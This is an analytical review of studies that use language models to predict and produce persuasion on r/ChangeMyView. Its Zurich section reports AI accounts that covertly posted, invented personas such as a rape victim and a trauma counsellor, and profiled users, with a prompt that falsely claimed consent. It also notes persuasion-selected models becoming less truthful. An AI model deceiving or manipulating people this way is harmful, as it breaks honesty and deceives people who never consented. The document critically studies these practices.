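Clarity remains largely untested and is not among the 29 discovered qualities. "Conceptual clarification" (57.4%) sounds similar but refers to disputing definitions, and an organised rebuttal can still be hard to read. The list that GPT-5.4 wrote in advance includes "clarity of expression", meaning that wording and structure make a reply easy to follow, and "economy of argument". Arnaudo and colleagues report only how well that list predicts as a whole, so it is unclear whether these ratings helped.

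The indirect evidence is mostly negative. The 2016 readability score did not distinguish winning from losing opening replies. Gong and colleagues measured logic and cohesion by counting connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". This measure had no detectable association with deltas, but it was one of the strongest predictors on a collection where crowd workers chose the more convincing of two arguments. Connecting words may make an argument look better to a bystander without making it more likely to change an OP's mind. But counting them is a crude measure of clarity, because a confusing reply can contain many of them.

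### Whether length explains the positive results

All 19 significant qualities favour the winner, which is suspicious. A longer reply has more room for most of them, such as examples, exceptions, analogies and steps in an argument. The longer reply won in 59.3% of the 800 pairs, so anything that increases with length will also seem to go with winning.

Suppose that a quality has nothing to do with persuasion, but the longer reply gets the higher rating in 90% of pairs. The winner will then have the higher rating in

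$$0.9 \times 0.593 + 0.1 \times 0.407 = 0.574$$

of pairs, or 57.4%. That is almost exactly the figure for outside evidence. If the longer reply always got the higher rating, the figure would be 59.3%. Only concrete examples and qualified claims exceed that, by about one point or less. Meanwhile the qualities that need little space, such as combative tone and rhetorical questions, are close to 50%.

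Telling the LLM to ignore length may stop it from rating a reply higher for being long, but it does not solve the problem, because a long reply with four examples still contains more examples than a short one with one. The paper gives no results for pairs of similar length. The nearest substitute is a 2016 test in which Tan and colleagues cut both replies to the same length. Hedges and phrases like "for example", which correspond to the two highest-rated qualities, lost their association with winning in that test, while links kept theirs.

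On the other hand, length may be part of how these qualities persuade. An example takes words, so if it persuades the OP, controlling for length also removes some of the example's effect. *The language of opinion change on social media* makes this point about its own regression on r/ChangeMyView comments, where some kinds of content usually took more words to express than others. The true effect of a concrete example is therefore probably between zero and the effect implied by the 60.4% figure. An experiment could settle this by adding an example to some replies and equally long filler to others.

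Length also helps identify persuasive replies outside the 2016 pairs. In discussions collected for *What Gets Echoed?* (2019), persuasive comments averaged 218 words, compared with 99 for all comments, though the second figure includes many brief remarks. For *PerSo* (2026), Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues collected 200 pairs from discussions between January 2024 and October 2025. Choosing the longer reply was right in 65.5% of them. Four types of classifier trained on 14 surface features, including length, scored between 62.5% and 68.0%.

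In the same study, LLMs gave each reply a score from 1 to 4, with no ties allowed. Four of the 15 models and settings did worse than the length rule. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, scored 76.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%. Three people who tried 20 of the pairs got 40%, 65% and 75%, but so few pairs give only weak evidence of human ability.

To see how much length had helped the models, the team removed the 33 pairs in which the winning reply was about five or more times as long as the losing one. Qwen's accuracy fell to 71.3% on the remaining 167 pairs. The published counts imply that it had chosen the longer reply in all 33 removed pairs. The length rule had also been right in all 33, so its accuracy fell too, to 58.7% (98 correct answers). Qwen's lead over the length rule therefore grew slightly, from 10.5 percentage points to 12.6, so Qwen's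 choices must reflect more than length.

That lead is much larger than the 3.4 points by which the discovered qualities beat word count on the 2016 pairs. Qwen3.5 may be a better judge than GPT-5.4 Mini. Zamani and colleagues' pairs are also easier in one respect, because the winner had to have more upvotes than the loser. A model could do well on such pairs by predicting what the forum's readers like, even if it couldn't predict what would persuade the OP. Readers may also upvote a reply because it has earned a delta.

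### Testing for memorised answers

If GPT-5.4 Mini had learned from these old public discussions which replies won, it might rate those replies higher, and the regression would then be using ratings that already reflected the outcomes. Arnaudo and colleagues tested for this by comparing the model's verdicts with and without the forum's name. Naming the forum did not make the verdicts more accurate. Of 1,600 replies, the model judged 185 correctly only when the forum was unnamed and 184 correctly only when it was named.

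The pattern of mistakes also counts against memorisation. If GPT-5.4 Mini had memorised the outcomes, it should have identified winning replies as well as losing ones. It missed most of the winning replies, which suggests that it generally tends to predict "no change".

However, this test does not rule out memorisation. The model saw the same post and reply in both versions, so if it had memorised a discussion, the text alone might have been enough for it to recall the outcome. The name would then have made no difference, which is what the team found. The model's low accuracy is stronger evidence against memorisation.

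Other tests check whether a model remembers the text itself. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to pick the original wording of place descriptions from among altered versions. A model might prefer the original because it reads better, so the researchers repeated the quiz with 200 descriptions that had never been published. GPT-6 Luna favoured the original for 47.2% of the items in both sets, which suggests that it preferred the style rather than remembered the text. A similar quiz on forum replies could use newly written replies as the control. It would show whether a model remembered a reply, but not whether it knew that the reply had won.

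*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) proposes testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's examples in their published order than in a shuffled order. If the model was not trained on the dataset file, the published order should be no more probable than a shuffled one. The test could reveal that a model was trained on the Winning Arguments file, but it would not detect training on the same discussions from Reddit.

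### A hybrid that scored 82%

Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) report a much higher score in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*. Their list of qualities comes from earlier psychology experiments in which people wrote messages meant to persuade or attract attention. Ten raters per message judged how interesting, truthful or shareable it was and reported their own beliefs before and after reading it. Hoang and colleagues had three LLMs rate forum replies from 1 to 5 on eight such qualities, then used the earlier experiments to convert the ratings into a predicted change of belief.

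The ratings and the predicted change went into a random forest, which trains many decision trees (300 here) on random parts of the data and lets them vote. The training data were the 3,456 pairs from 2016, and the test data were the usual 807:

| Model | Asked directly which reply is more persuasive | Predicted change of belief only | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.9% | 54.3% | 73.2% |
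| Gemma 2 9B | 56.9% | 63.8% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7% | 58.2% | 72.6% |

No other method comes close to 82% on these pairs. That would be remarkable for a small model whose direct verdicts were the worst of the three, but the way the team collected the ratings may be a less interesting explanation.

Each prompt contained both replies, labelled "comment1" and "comment2", and asked for ratings of both. The paper does not mention shuffling their order. If the winner was always comment1, any consistent effect of position on the ratings would reveal the answer. For example, if Gemma tended to give the first comment slightly lower marks for holding attention and slightly higher ones for positivity, the forest would learn to associate that combination with a delta, and this would also work on the test pairs, which have the same order. A model with a strong position bias could then be a poor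 direct judge and still produce ratings that let the forest predict the winner very well. Labruna and colleagues found this kind of bias in Gemma 3, a later model in the same series.

The paper's figures cannot confirm this suspicion. Arnaudo and colleagues avoided the problem by rating each reply in a separate prompt and randomly ordering each pair for the regression. Their score was much lower, as one would expect if order had inflated the 82%. But they also used a different model, different qualities and about a ninth as many training pairs, so the comparison is not decisive.

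Unlike the direct judges, the forest labelled each reply as successful or not. The published percentages for Llama and Mixtral correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,614 single replies. Labelling single replies is normally harder than choosing between two, but the LLM had seen the rival reply when it rated each one, so its ratings could already include a comparison.

The baselines were also weak. Apart from the direct verdicts and the predicted change of belief, the only baseline was a regression on word frequencies, which scored 56.5%. The paper doesn't compare against the 2016 overlap features, which score 65% on these pairs, or word count, which scores about 60%.

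Hoang and colleagues also measured which ratings mattered most by scrambling one at a time and recording how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The most useful ratings were how interesting a reply would be if true, how influential and shareable it seemed, and how well it held attention, while truthfulness was among the least useful. The team suggests that curiosity makes people think harder about a message, and that replies on this forum may vary too little in truthfulness for it to matter.

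The finding about curiosity resembles the one in *ARGUS*, where curiosity was the narrative feature most strongly associated with deltas. But if the order of the replies can be inferred from the ratings, the most useful ratings may be those that differ most between first and second position. The three models also agreed relatively little on which replies would be interesting if true, which is surprising if that quality predicts persuasion well. Swapping the two comments in every prompt and rating them again would show how much of the 82% depends on their order.

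## Forecasting the probability that a view will change

Freeborn and colleagues asked two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model, partway through discussions, how likely the original poster was to change their view. They used 3,051 posts from the 2016 collection, with 293,297 comments by 34,911 people. The larger model's raw forecasts were less accurate than predicting 50% every time. Rescaling made them more accurate, but probably not enough to beat always predicting the base rate.

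### Why a probability can help when a yes or no can't

Deltas are so rare that a yes-or-no judge is usually most accurate when it predicts no delta. Suppose one reply to the free-bus post has a 2% chance of a delta and another has a 12% chance. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for both, but probability forecasts would show that the second reply is six times as likely to succeed.

A probability forecast also lets users choose the threshold for acting on it, which might be 10% for one user and 60% for another. The models that Chen and colleagues tested each applied their own threshold.

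The method comes from *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024), in which models read part of a conversation and estimated the probability of an outcome. The eight tasks included predicting whether bargainers would reach a deal, whether a dispute between Wikipedia editors would turn into a personal attack, and whether someone would donate to charity.

### Calibration and the Brier score

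Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 30% of the discussions given a 30% chance of a delta should end in one. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 30% of all discussions end in a delta, a forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which discussions are more likely to end in one.

The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and a failure to distinguish between cases. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a delta and 0 for none:

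$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, usually someone who always predicts the base rate $b$ and therefore scores $b(1-b)$:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{b(1-b)}$$

A positive skill score means that the forecasts beat the base rate, and a negative one means that they do worse. Here are two invented forecasters judging the same four discussions:

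| Post argues for | Delta? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free buses | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Banning homework | no | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Ending tipping | yes | 30% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.81 |
| School uniforms | no | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | | 0.225 | | 0.405 |

Half the discussions ended in a delta, so always predicting the base rate scores 0.25. The cautious forecaster has a skill score of 0.10 and the bold one has −0.62. The bold forecaster scores worse only because of overconfidence, since both rank the discussions in the same order and, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes, both are right about two of the four.

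Even an ideal forecaster can't expect a score of zero, because outcomes are partly chance. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, split the expected score accordingly. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, it is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

When the true chance of a delta is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46.

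### From an answer out of ten to a rescaled probability

The prompt describes Llama as an expert at predicting the beliefs and actions of others. It includes the OP's title and post, the discussion so far, and the question of whether the OP will change their opinion, with instructions to think step by step and answer from 1 to 10. The formula $(k-1)/9$ converts an answer $k$ into a probability, so a 3 becomes 22% and an 8 becomes 78%.

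This conversion assumes that the points on the model's scale are evenly spaced probabilities. If an answer of 8 means only "more likely than not", the forecast will be too confident. A wrong answer of 1 or 10 gets the largest possible penalty, because the formula converts these answers to 0% and 100%. Sicilia and Alikhani instead divided the answer by 10, which converts a 1 to 10%.

Rescaling corrects such habits using conversations whose outcomes are known. In the version by Sicilia and colleagues, about 250 examples are enough. The formula converts the forecast into log-odds, shrinks or stretches them by $\tau$, shifts them by $\beta$ and converts the result back:

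$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z/\tau - \beta)}}$$

Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% need a small adjustment first, since their log-odds are infinite. Suppose the model's forecasts on the examples are too extreme and too pessimistic, and the best values are $\tau = 4$ and $\beta = -0.5$. The forecast for an answer of 8 then falls from 78% to 69%, and the forecast for an answer of 3 rises from 22% to 55%.

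The 8 still ranks above the 3 for any positive $\tau$. Rescaling can therefore repair calibration, but it can't make a model better at recognising which discussions will succeed.

### Comparing the forecasts with the base rate

Freeborn and colleagues describe the improved forecasts as "fine-tuned for scaling", but also say that they did not update the model's weights. The improvement presumably comes from rescaling of this kind. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, with the regressions on rhetorical strategies for comparison:

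| Forecast | Brier score | F1 | Better than the base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, raw | 0.31 | 0.56 | no |
| Llama 3.1 70B, rescaled | 0.24 | 0.78 | probably not |
| Regressions on strategies | not published | not published | unknown |

The raw forecasts are certainly worse than always predicting the base rate, because that can never score worse than 0.25. The rescaled forecasts, which scored 0.24, beat the base rate only if between 40% and 60% of discussions ended in a delta.

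The F1 of 0.78 suggests that the share was higher. Answering yes every time gives an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the share, and this equals 0.78 when $b$ is about 64%. If the share was 64%, always predicting 64% would have a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than Llama's 0.24. The rescaled model would then have a skill score of about −0.04, and its F1 would have risen only because rescaling pushed nearly every forecast above 50%, as it did with both answers in the example.

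A Brier score as poor as 0.24 makes it unlikely that the model really sorted the discussions well. A calibrated forecaster who was right 78% of the time, giving a probability of 78% or 22% each time, would score 0.17.

The earlier experiments show that this approach can beat the base rate, though not by much. These are Brier scores averaged over the eight tasks:

| Model | No help | Told the average outcome | Rescaled | Both |
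|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.238 | 0.218 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.221 |

With both kinds of help, GPT-4 had a skill score of 8.5% and Llama 2 had 2.3%. Stating in the prompt how often such conversations end in the outcome helped Llama 2 as much as rescaling did. The prompt that Freeborn and colleagues describe doesn't include this figure, which may be one reason the raw forecasts did so badly.

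Sicilia and colleagues also used the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" as its forecast. For Llama 2, this gave a Brier score of 0.661 before rescaling and about 0.23 afterwards, still no better than forecasting the base rate. Forecasts that the model wrote out as numbers were more reliable.

### Which strategies predicted a delta

To find out what the successful replies were doing, Freeborn and colleagues had an LLM describe each reply's strategies in one or two words. GPT-4 sorted the resulting 1,700 or so phrases into ten categories, which the team then edited. They fitted three logistic regressions: one with only the strategies, one that added Llama's forecast, and one that also multiplied each strategy by the forecast. The last did best, and it gave these coefficients:

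| Strategy | Coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | yes |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | yes |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | no |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 | no |
| Setting boundaries and limitations | −0.10 | no |
| Reframing and redefining | −0.11 | no |
| Providing alternative perspectives | −0.14 | no |
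| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | yes |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | yes |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | yes |

The paper says that adding strategies "markedly improves predictive power", but without Brier scores for the regressions, the size of the improvement is unclear. Comparing the regressions with the raw forecasts would also be unfair, because a regression trained on deltas normally learns the base rate through its constant term. It could therefore beat raw Llama even if the strategies had no predictive value.

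In a companion paper, Freeborn and colleagues illustrate the result with an OP who prefers a high-paying, unpleasant job to an enjoyable one that pays less. One challenger begins with "the problem with that line of thinking", which is that it leaves out happiness. Another agrees that money matters up to a point, argues that enjoyment matters more beyond it, and describes turning down a better-paid offer. The second challenger's discussion led to a delta. They propose that people weigh evidence in light of background beliefs, such as whether the other person understands the problem, and that a concession brings those beliefs closer together before the challenger presents evidence.

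The example fits that explanation, but the successful reply also contains a personal story and a more precise claim. The regressions don't control for length, topic or a reply's position in the discussion, as the companion paper acknowledges. Friendly discussions may also produce both concessions and deltas, without one causing the other. Neither paper says whether the team excluded the OP's own comments from the labelling. An OP who is conceding points halfway through the discussion is likely to award a delta, so counting those comments would inflate the coefficient.

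The team checked the labels only lightly, inspecting 200 replies. They found the concession and challenge labels convincing and the empathy labels moderately convincing.

The third regression also doesn't support the companion paper's conclusion that concession helps most when the OP's chance of changing their view is moderate. In this regression, a strategy's effect on the log-odds can only rise or fall steadily with Llama's forecast, so it can't peak in the middle. Any fixed effect on the odds looks largest in the middle once it is converted into percentages. For example, a coefficient of 0.86 multiplies the odds by 2.4, which turns a 2% chance into 5%, 50% into 70% and 98% into 99%.

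Concession has less support in hand-labelled data. In one of the three samples behind Musi and colleagues' near-even result, concession was significantly less common in winning replies. They suggest that OPs on a forum devoted to understanding other people's views may treat "I agree with you that..." as routine politeness. They counted a concession only when a reply accepted a point and then contrasted it with another using "but", "though", "however" or "while". The broader category of "conceding and compromising" also includes finding common ground, which might matter more than this pattern.

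### Reversal, modification and concession

A forecast of 40% for a delta doesn't say how far the OP is likely to move. Freeborn and colleagues separate three outcomes:

- **Reversal:** the OP explicitly abandons the original view. The author of the bus post now thinks that the city should keep fares.
- **Modification:** the OP revises or qualifies the view. Buses should be free, but only for people on low incomes.
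- **Concession:** the OP grants a good point without fully changing their mind. Night buses do need funding, but all buses should still be free.

Here the concession comes from the OP, whereas in the table of strategies it comes from the challenger.

The distinction remains conceptual because the team didn't label the deltas by type, and every forecast and regression predicts only whether there was a delta. Empathy might produce many small concessions while a direct challenge produces a few reversals, but the coefficients would look the same as if empathy simply worked better.

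A model could forecast reversals, modifications and concessions separately. Sicilia and colleagues note that their method can handle several outcomes by asking a separate question about each. A forecast for the bus post might then be 5% for a reversal, 20% for a modification, 15% for a concession and 60% for no delta. To score it, researchers would need to label past deltas by type, perhaps using the explanations OPs must give when awarding them.

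Some changes may be temporary. In the chatbot experiment by Moore and colleagues, about half of the people hardly changed their views, while the rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly reverted. A delta records the OP's view at one moment, so the lasting change could be smaller than the one it records.

### Would a current model do better?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1, released in 2024, forecast belief change about as well as other models of its time. In the study, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden aim, and four models predicted each person's belief afterwards on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.44 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

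Even so, Llama's RMSE was 21.9 points and the standard deviation of the actual changes was about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been about as accurate. Llama's predictions were also 2.8 points too high on average, while GPT-4o's were 1.3 points too low, so a correction learned for one model wouldn't suit another.

Among newer models, calibration varies with the subject. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports raw Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130 for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini on whether cancer trials would be completed, much better than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, or 0.148 after rescaling. But in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both did worse at judging scientific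 evidence than a constant forecast of 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. The estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, but its AUC was 0.71, so the problems it solved tended to be those to which it had given higher probabilities. Rescaling the probabilities would help a forecaster like this much more than one that can't rank the cases.

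Ranking replies is still the main difficulty on the forum, even for newer models. GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time in the balanced test by Chen and colleagues. If it said yes to half of those replies, the best forecasts from its answers would be 59% after each yes and 41% after each no. These forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.242, compared with 0.25 for the base rate, which is a skill score of about 3%. A probability from the same model could do better, because it would also separate the more certain yes answers from the less certain ones.

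## Using a judge to choose which reply to post: the Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, using an LLM judge to choose each reply from 16 drafts. The replies won deltas at three to six times the human rate. The judge's contribution is unknown because the team used it for every reply. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and after an outcry the team decided not to publish a full paper. The main source for the results is an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which the team wrote before the experiment ended.

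### From sixteen drafts to one reply

The team's system handled each new post in six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that nobody could answer without knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing topic and readability across them.
3. In the "personalised" condition only, an LLM read the OP's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
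4. LLMs wrote 16 drafts. In the "generic" condition they had only the post, and in the personalised condition they also had the guesses about the OP. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the "community aligned" condition, the drafts came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on past replies with a delta.
5. An LLM judge ran a knockout tournament, comparing the drafts two at a time and dropping the loser, until one remained after four rounds.
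6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The team does not name the model it used as the judge. It also does not report whether it ran each pair of replies through the judge in both orders, the usual precaution against position bias.

### How often the replies won a delta

| Who wrote the reply | Share with a delta | 95% interval |
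|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI results cover 478 posts. If the three conditions were about equally large, each had roughly 160 posts, and the replies earned about 29, 27 and 14 deltas. Personalised replies therefore earned only about two more deltas than generic ones. With groups this small, a difference of less than eight percentage points can't be distinguished from chance, so the experiment can't show whether personalisation helped.

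The comparison favours people in one respect, because the team counted a person's root reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread below it. But people's root replies also include brief questions to the OP, while the AI replies were nearly all full arguments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the AI comments. Their median length was 226 words, more than twice the average for human comments in an earlier collection from the forum. The AI replies also arrived early, which is an advantage on this forum. The Zurich team reports that its results hold after controlling for timing, but gives no figures.

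The team also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of these users and 98% of the "experts" among them, who had each already earned at least 30 deltas. This comparison may be less fair than the one with root replies. If it counts all of a user's comments, someone who takes three comments to win a delta from an OP has a success rate of one in three for that discussion. The AI accounts rarely commented more than once in a discussion, so almost every delta they won was for a single comment.

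Many of the AI replies had another advantage because they could invent a personal history. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a prompt from the study that ruled out lying about facts but included the words "you are allowed to make up a persona". He argues in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) that the result might show only that debaters, whether people or machines, do better when they can fabricate experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the archived comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience. The archive doesn't record each comment's experimental condition, so nobody can use it to check whether comments with personas won more deltas than others in the same condition. In the 2016 matched pairs, replies with more personal experience were no more likely to win, but the people who wrote them could not tailor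 a life story to each post.

Controlled studies have found much smaller differences in persuasiveness between AI and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. The studies' results varied widely, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, people and models in those studies wrote for the same task, whereas the human baseline in Zurich was whatever people posted, which probably explains part of the sixfold gap.

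### 478 posts or 1,783 comments

Press reports gave a much larger count. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* (2025), the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That is a success rate of 7.7%, about half the average in the abstract.

The counts differ because the press figure includes every comment the accounts made during the experiment, while the abstract covers only 1,061 posts. The team then discarded the 583 posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. Follow-up comments explain little of the gap, since the archived comments come from 1,515 separate discussions. Nobody appears to have published a full breakdown connecting these figures.

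Discarding deleted posts probably raised the published rates, because an OP who deletes a post soon after writing it has little chance to award a delta. The 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas, which leaves about 67 for the other 1,305 comments, or 5%. The comparison with the human baseline is still fair if the team left deleted posts out of that too, but the abstract doesn't make this clear.

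In the worst case, where none of the 583 discarded posts produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The rate from the press figures is nearly three times the human rate. The AI replies therefore did better than the average human reply by any of these counts, but "six times better" depends on which posts are included.

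### How much the judge could have added

The team used the judge in all three conditions, so a high success rate could come from good drafts, good selection or both. To measure the judge's effect, the team would have had to post a randomly chosen draft under some posts and the judge's choice under others.

What is known about LLM judges suggests that selection added little. The best of 16 drafts has to win four matches to survive the tournament. If the judge is right with probability $p$ each time, the best draft survives with probability $p^4$. GPT-5.4 Mini was right about 57% of the time on matched pairs, and a judge with that accuracy would keep the best draft in

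$$0.57^4 = 0.106$$

of tournaments, or about 11%. Choosing by coin toss would keep it in 6%.

A judge that misses the best draft may still choose a fairly good one, so a second calculation is useful. Suppose that each draft is equally likely to be strong, with a 20% chance of a delta, or weak, with a 10% chance. A match between two strong drafts always leaves a strong one, and a match between two weak drafts never does. The judge matters only in mixed matches, where it picks the strong draft with probability $p$. If a share $q$ of the drafts entering a round are strong, the share among the survivors is

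$$q' = q + (2p-1)\,q\,(1-q).$$

Applying this four times, starting from one half, gives the following results:

| Judge is right in | Best draft survives | Winner is a strong draft | Chance of a delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of matches (guessing) | 6% | 50% | 15.0% |
| 57% | 11% | 64% | 16.4% |
| 65% | 18% | 78% | 17.8% |
| 76% | 33% | 92% | 19.2% |

In this example, a judge with 57% accuracy raises the success rate by 1.4 percentage points. The Zurich experiment was far too small to detect such an effect. An experiment would need more than 10,000 posts with a judge and as many without one to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

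The actual gain could be smaller than the example suggests, because drafts by the same few models may be more alike than replies by two different people, which would make the judge's task harder. The gain could also be larger if some drafts were very poor, since even a weak judge could remove those.

There is better evidence that the drafting mattered. The community-aligned replies went through the same kind of tournament as the generic ones but won deltas about half as often. If the groups were the same size, that difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Training a model on winning replies evidently did not make it write more of them. The drafts in that condition also came from a single model, so the judge may have had less variety to choose from.

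The archive contains only the drafts the judge picked, so it can't show what the judge selected for. Jaidka and Ahmed had Llama 3.3 label the comments and found that 93.3% disagreed with or corrected the OP, 72.6% conceded or acknowledged something, and 74.8% cited outside sources such as studies or laws. The judge may have picked drafts for these features, or the models may have written nearly all their drafts this way.

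### Experiments that measured selection

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the missing comparison, but on political opinions in the UK rather than on Reddit. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults talked with LLMs that tried to persuade them on a political issue. Participants knew they might be talking to an AI, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

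The team selected messages with a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. Before each message, the persuading model wrote 12 candidates (20 in the last experiment), and the reward model chose one. Other participants talked with the same persuading models without this step, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of selection.

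| Persuading models | Extra persuasion from selection |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | +2.32 points |
| Commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 points, not significant |
| Commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 points |
| Commercial models, both experiments combined | +0.63 points |

Without selection, the commercial models in the third experiment moved opinions by roughly 10 points, so the 0.63 points added by selection is an improvement of about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. If selection had improved the Zurich replies by the same proportion, it would account for about one percentage point of the 17% success rate, close to the estimate from the tournament.

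The two settings are too different for this to be more than a rough guide. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real outcomes and made a choice before every message, in conversations that averaged seven turns. The Zurich judge made one choice per post, and the team mentions no training for it. Both differences suggest a smaller effect in Zurich. But the Zurich judge may have had more varied drafts to choose from, because they came from three different models.

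The other results from the UK experiments resemble those from Reddit. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added 0.26 points, which was not significant. Training on winning replies didn't help in the Zurich experiment either. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, too small an effect for the Zurich experiment to have detected.

Selecting replies with the reward model also made the Llama models slightly less truthful. They made about one more factual claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the team told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A reward model that favours messages with many factual claims may also select more errors, because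 nothing in its training penalises them.

### How OpenAI graded replies to posts from the forum

OpenAI has also used r/ChangeMyView to test persuasion, without posting there. For the evaluation in its *o3-mini system card* (2025), it collected existing posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators, not an LLM judge, then read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.

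OpenAI used 3,000 such grades to calculate the probability that a random AI reply would get a higher grade than a random human one. It was about 80–90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI describes this as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, but the figure isn't comparable with the 99th percentile from Zurich, which comes from ranking whole accounts by success rate.

The evaluators were also not the people who had written the posts, so the grades measure how persuasive the evaluators found the replies, not whether the replies changed the posters' views. Even so, the high grades are a further sign that the models could write good replies without a judge's help, since GPT-4o was one of the models that wrote the Zurich drafts and OpenAI's description of its test mentions no step for choosing among drafts.

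### Consent, and the arguments over it

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the experiment's accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

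The profiling of OPs drew separate criticism. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025) reproduces a prompt that falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and instructed the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the university's ethics board had originally approved a study of arguments based on values, and that the researchers did not seek approval when they switched to personalised replies.

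The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but said the study was important enough to justify it. They argued that people who meet a real manipulator online don't know it, so a realistic test needed participants who didn't know either. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) quotes them as writing that "an unaware setting was necessary". They also said that a team member had reviewed every comment and that none advocated harmful positions. That last claim is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's description of one account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

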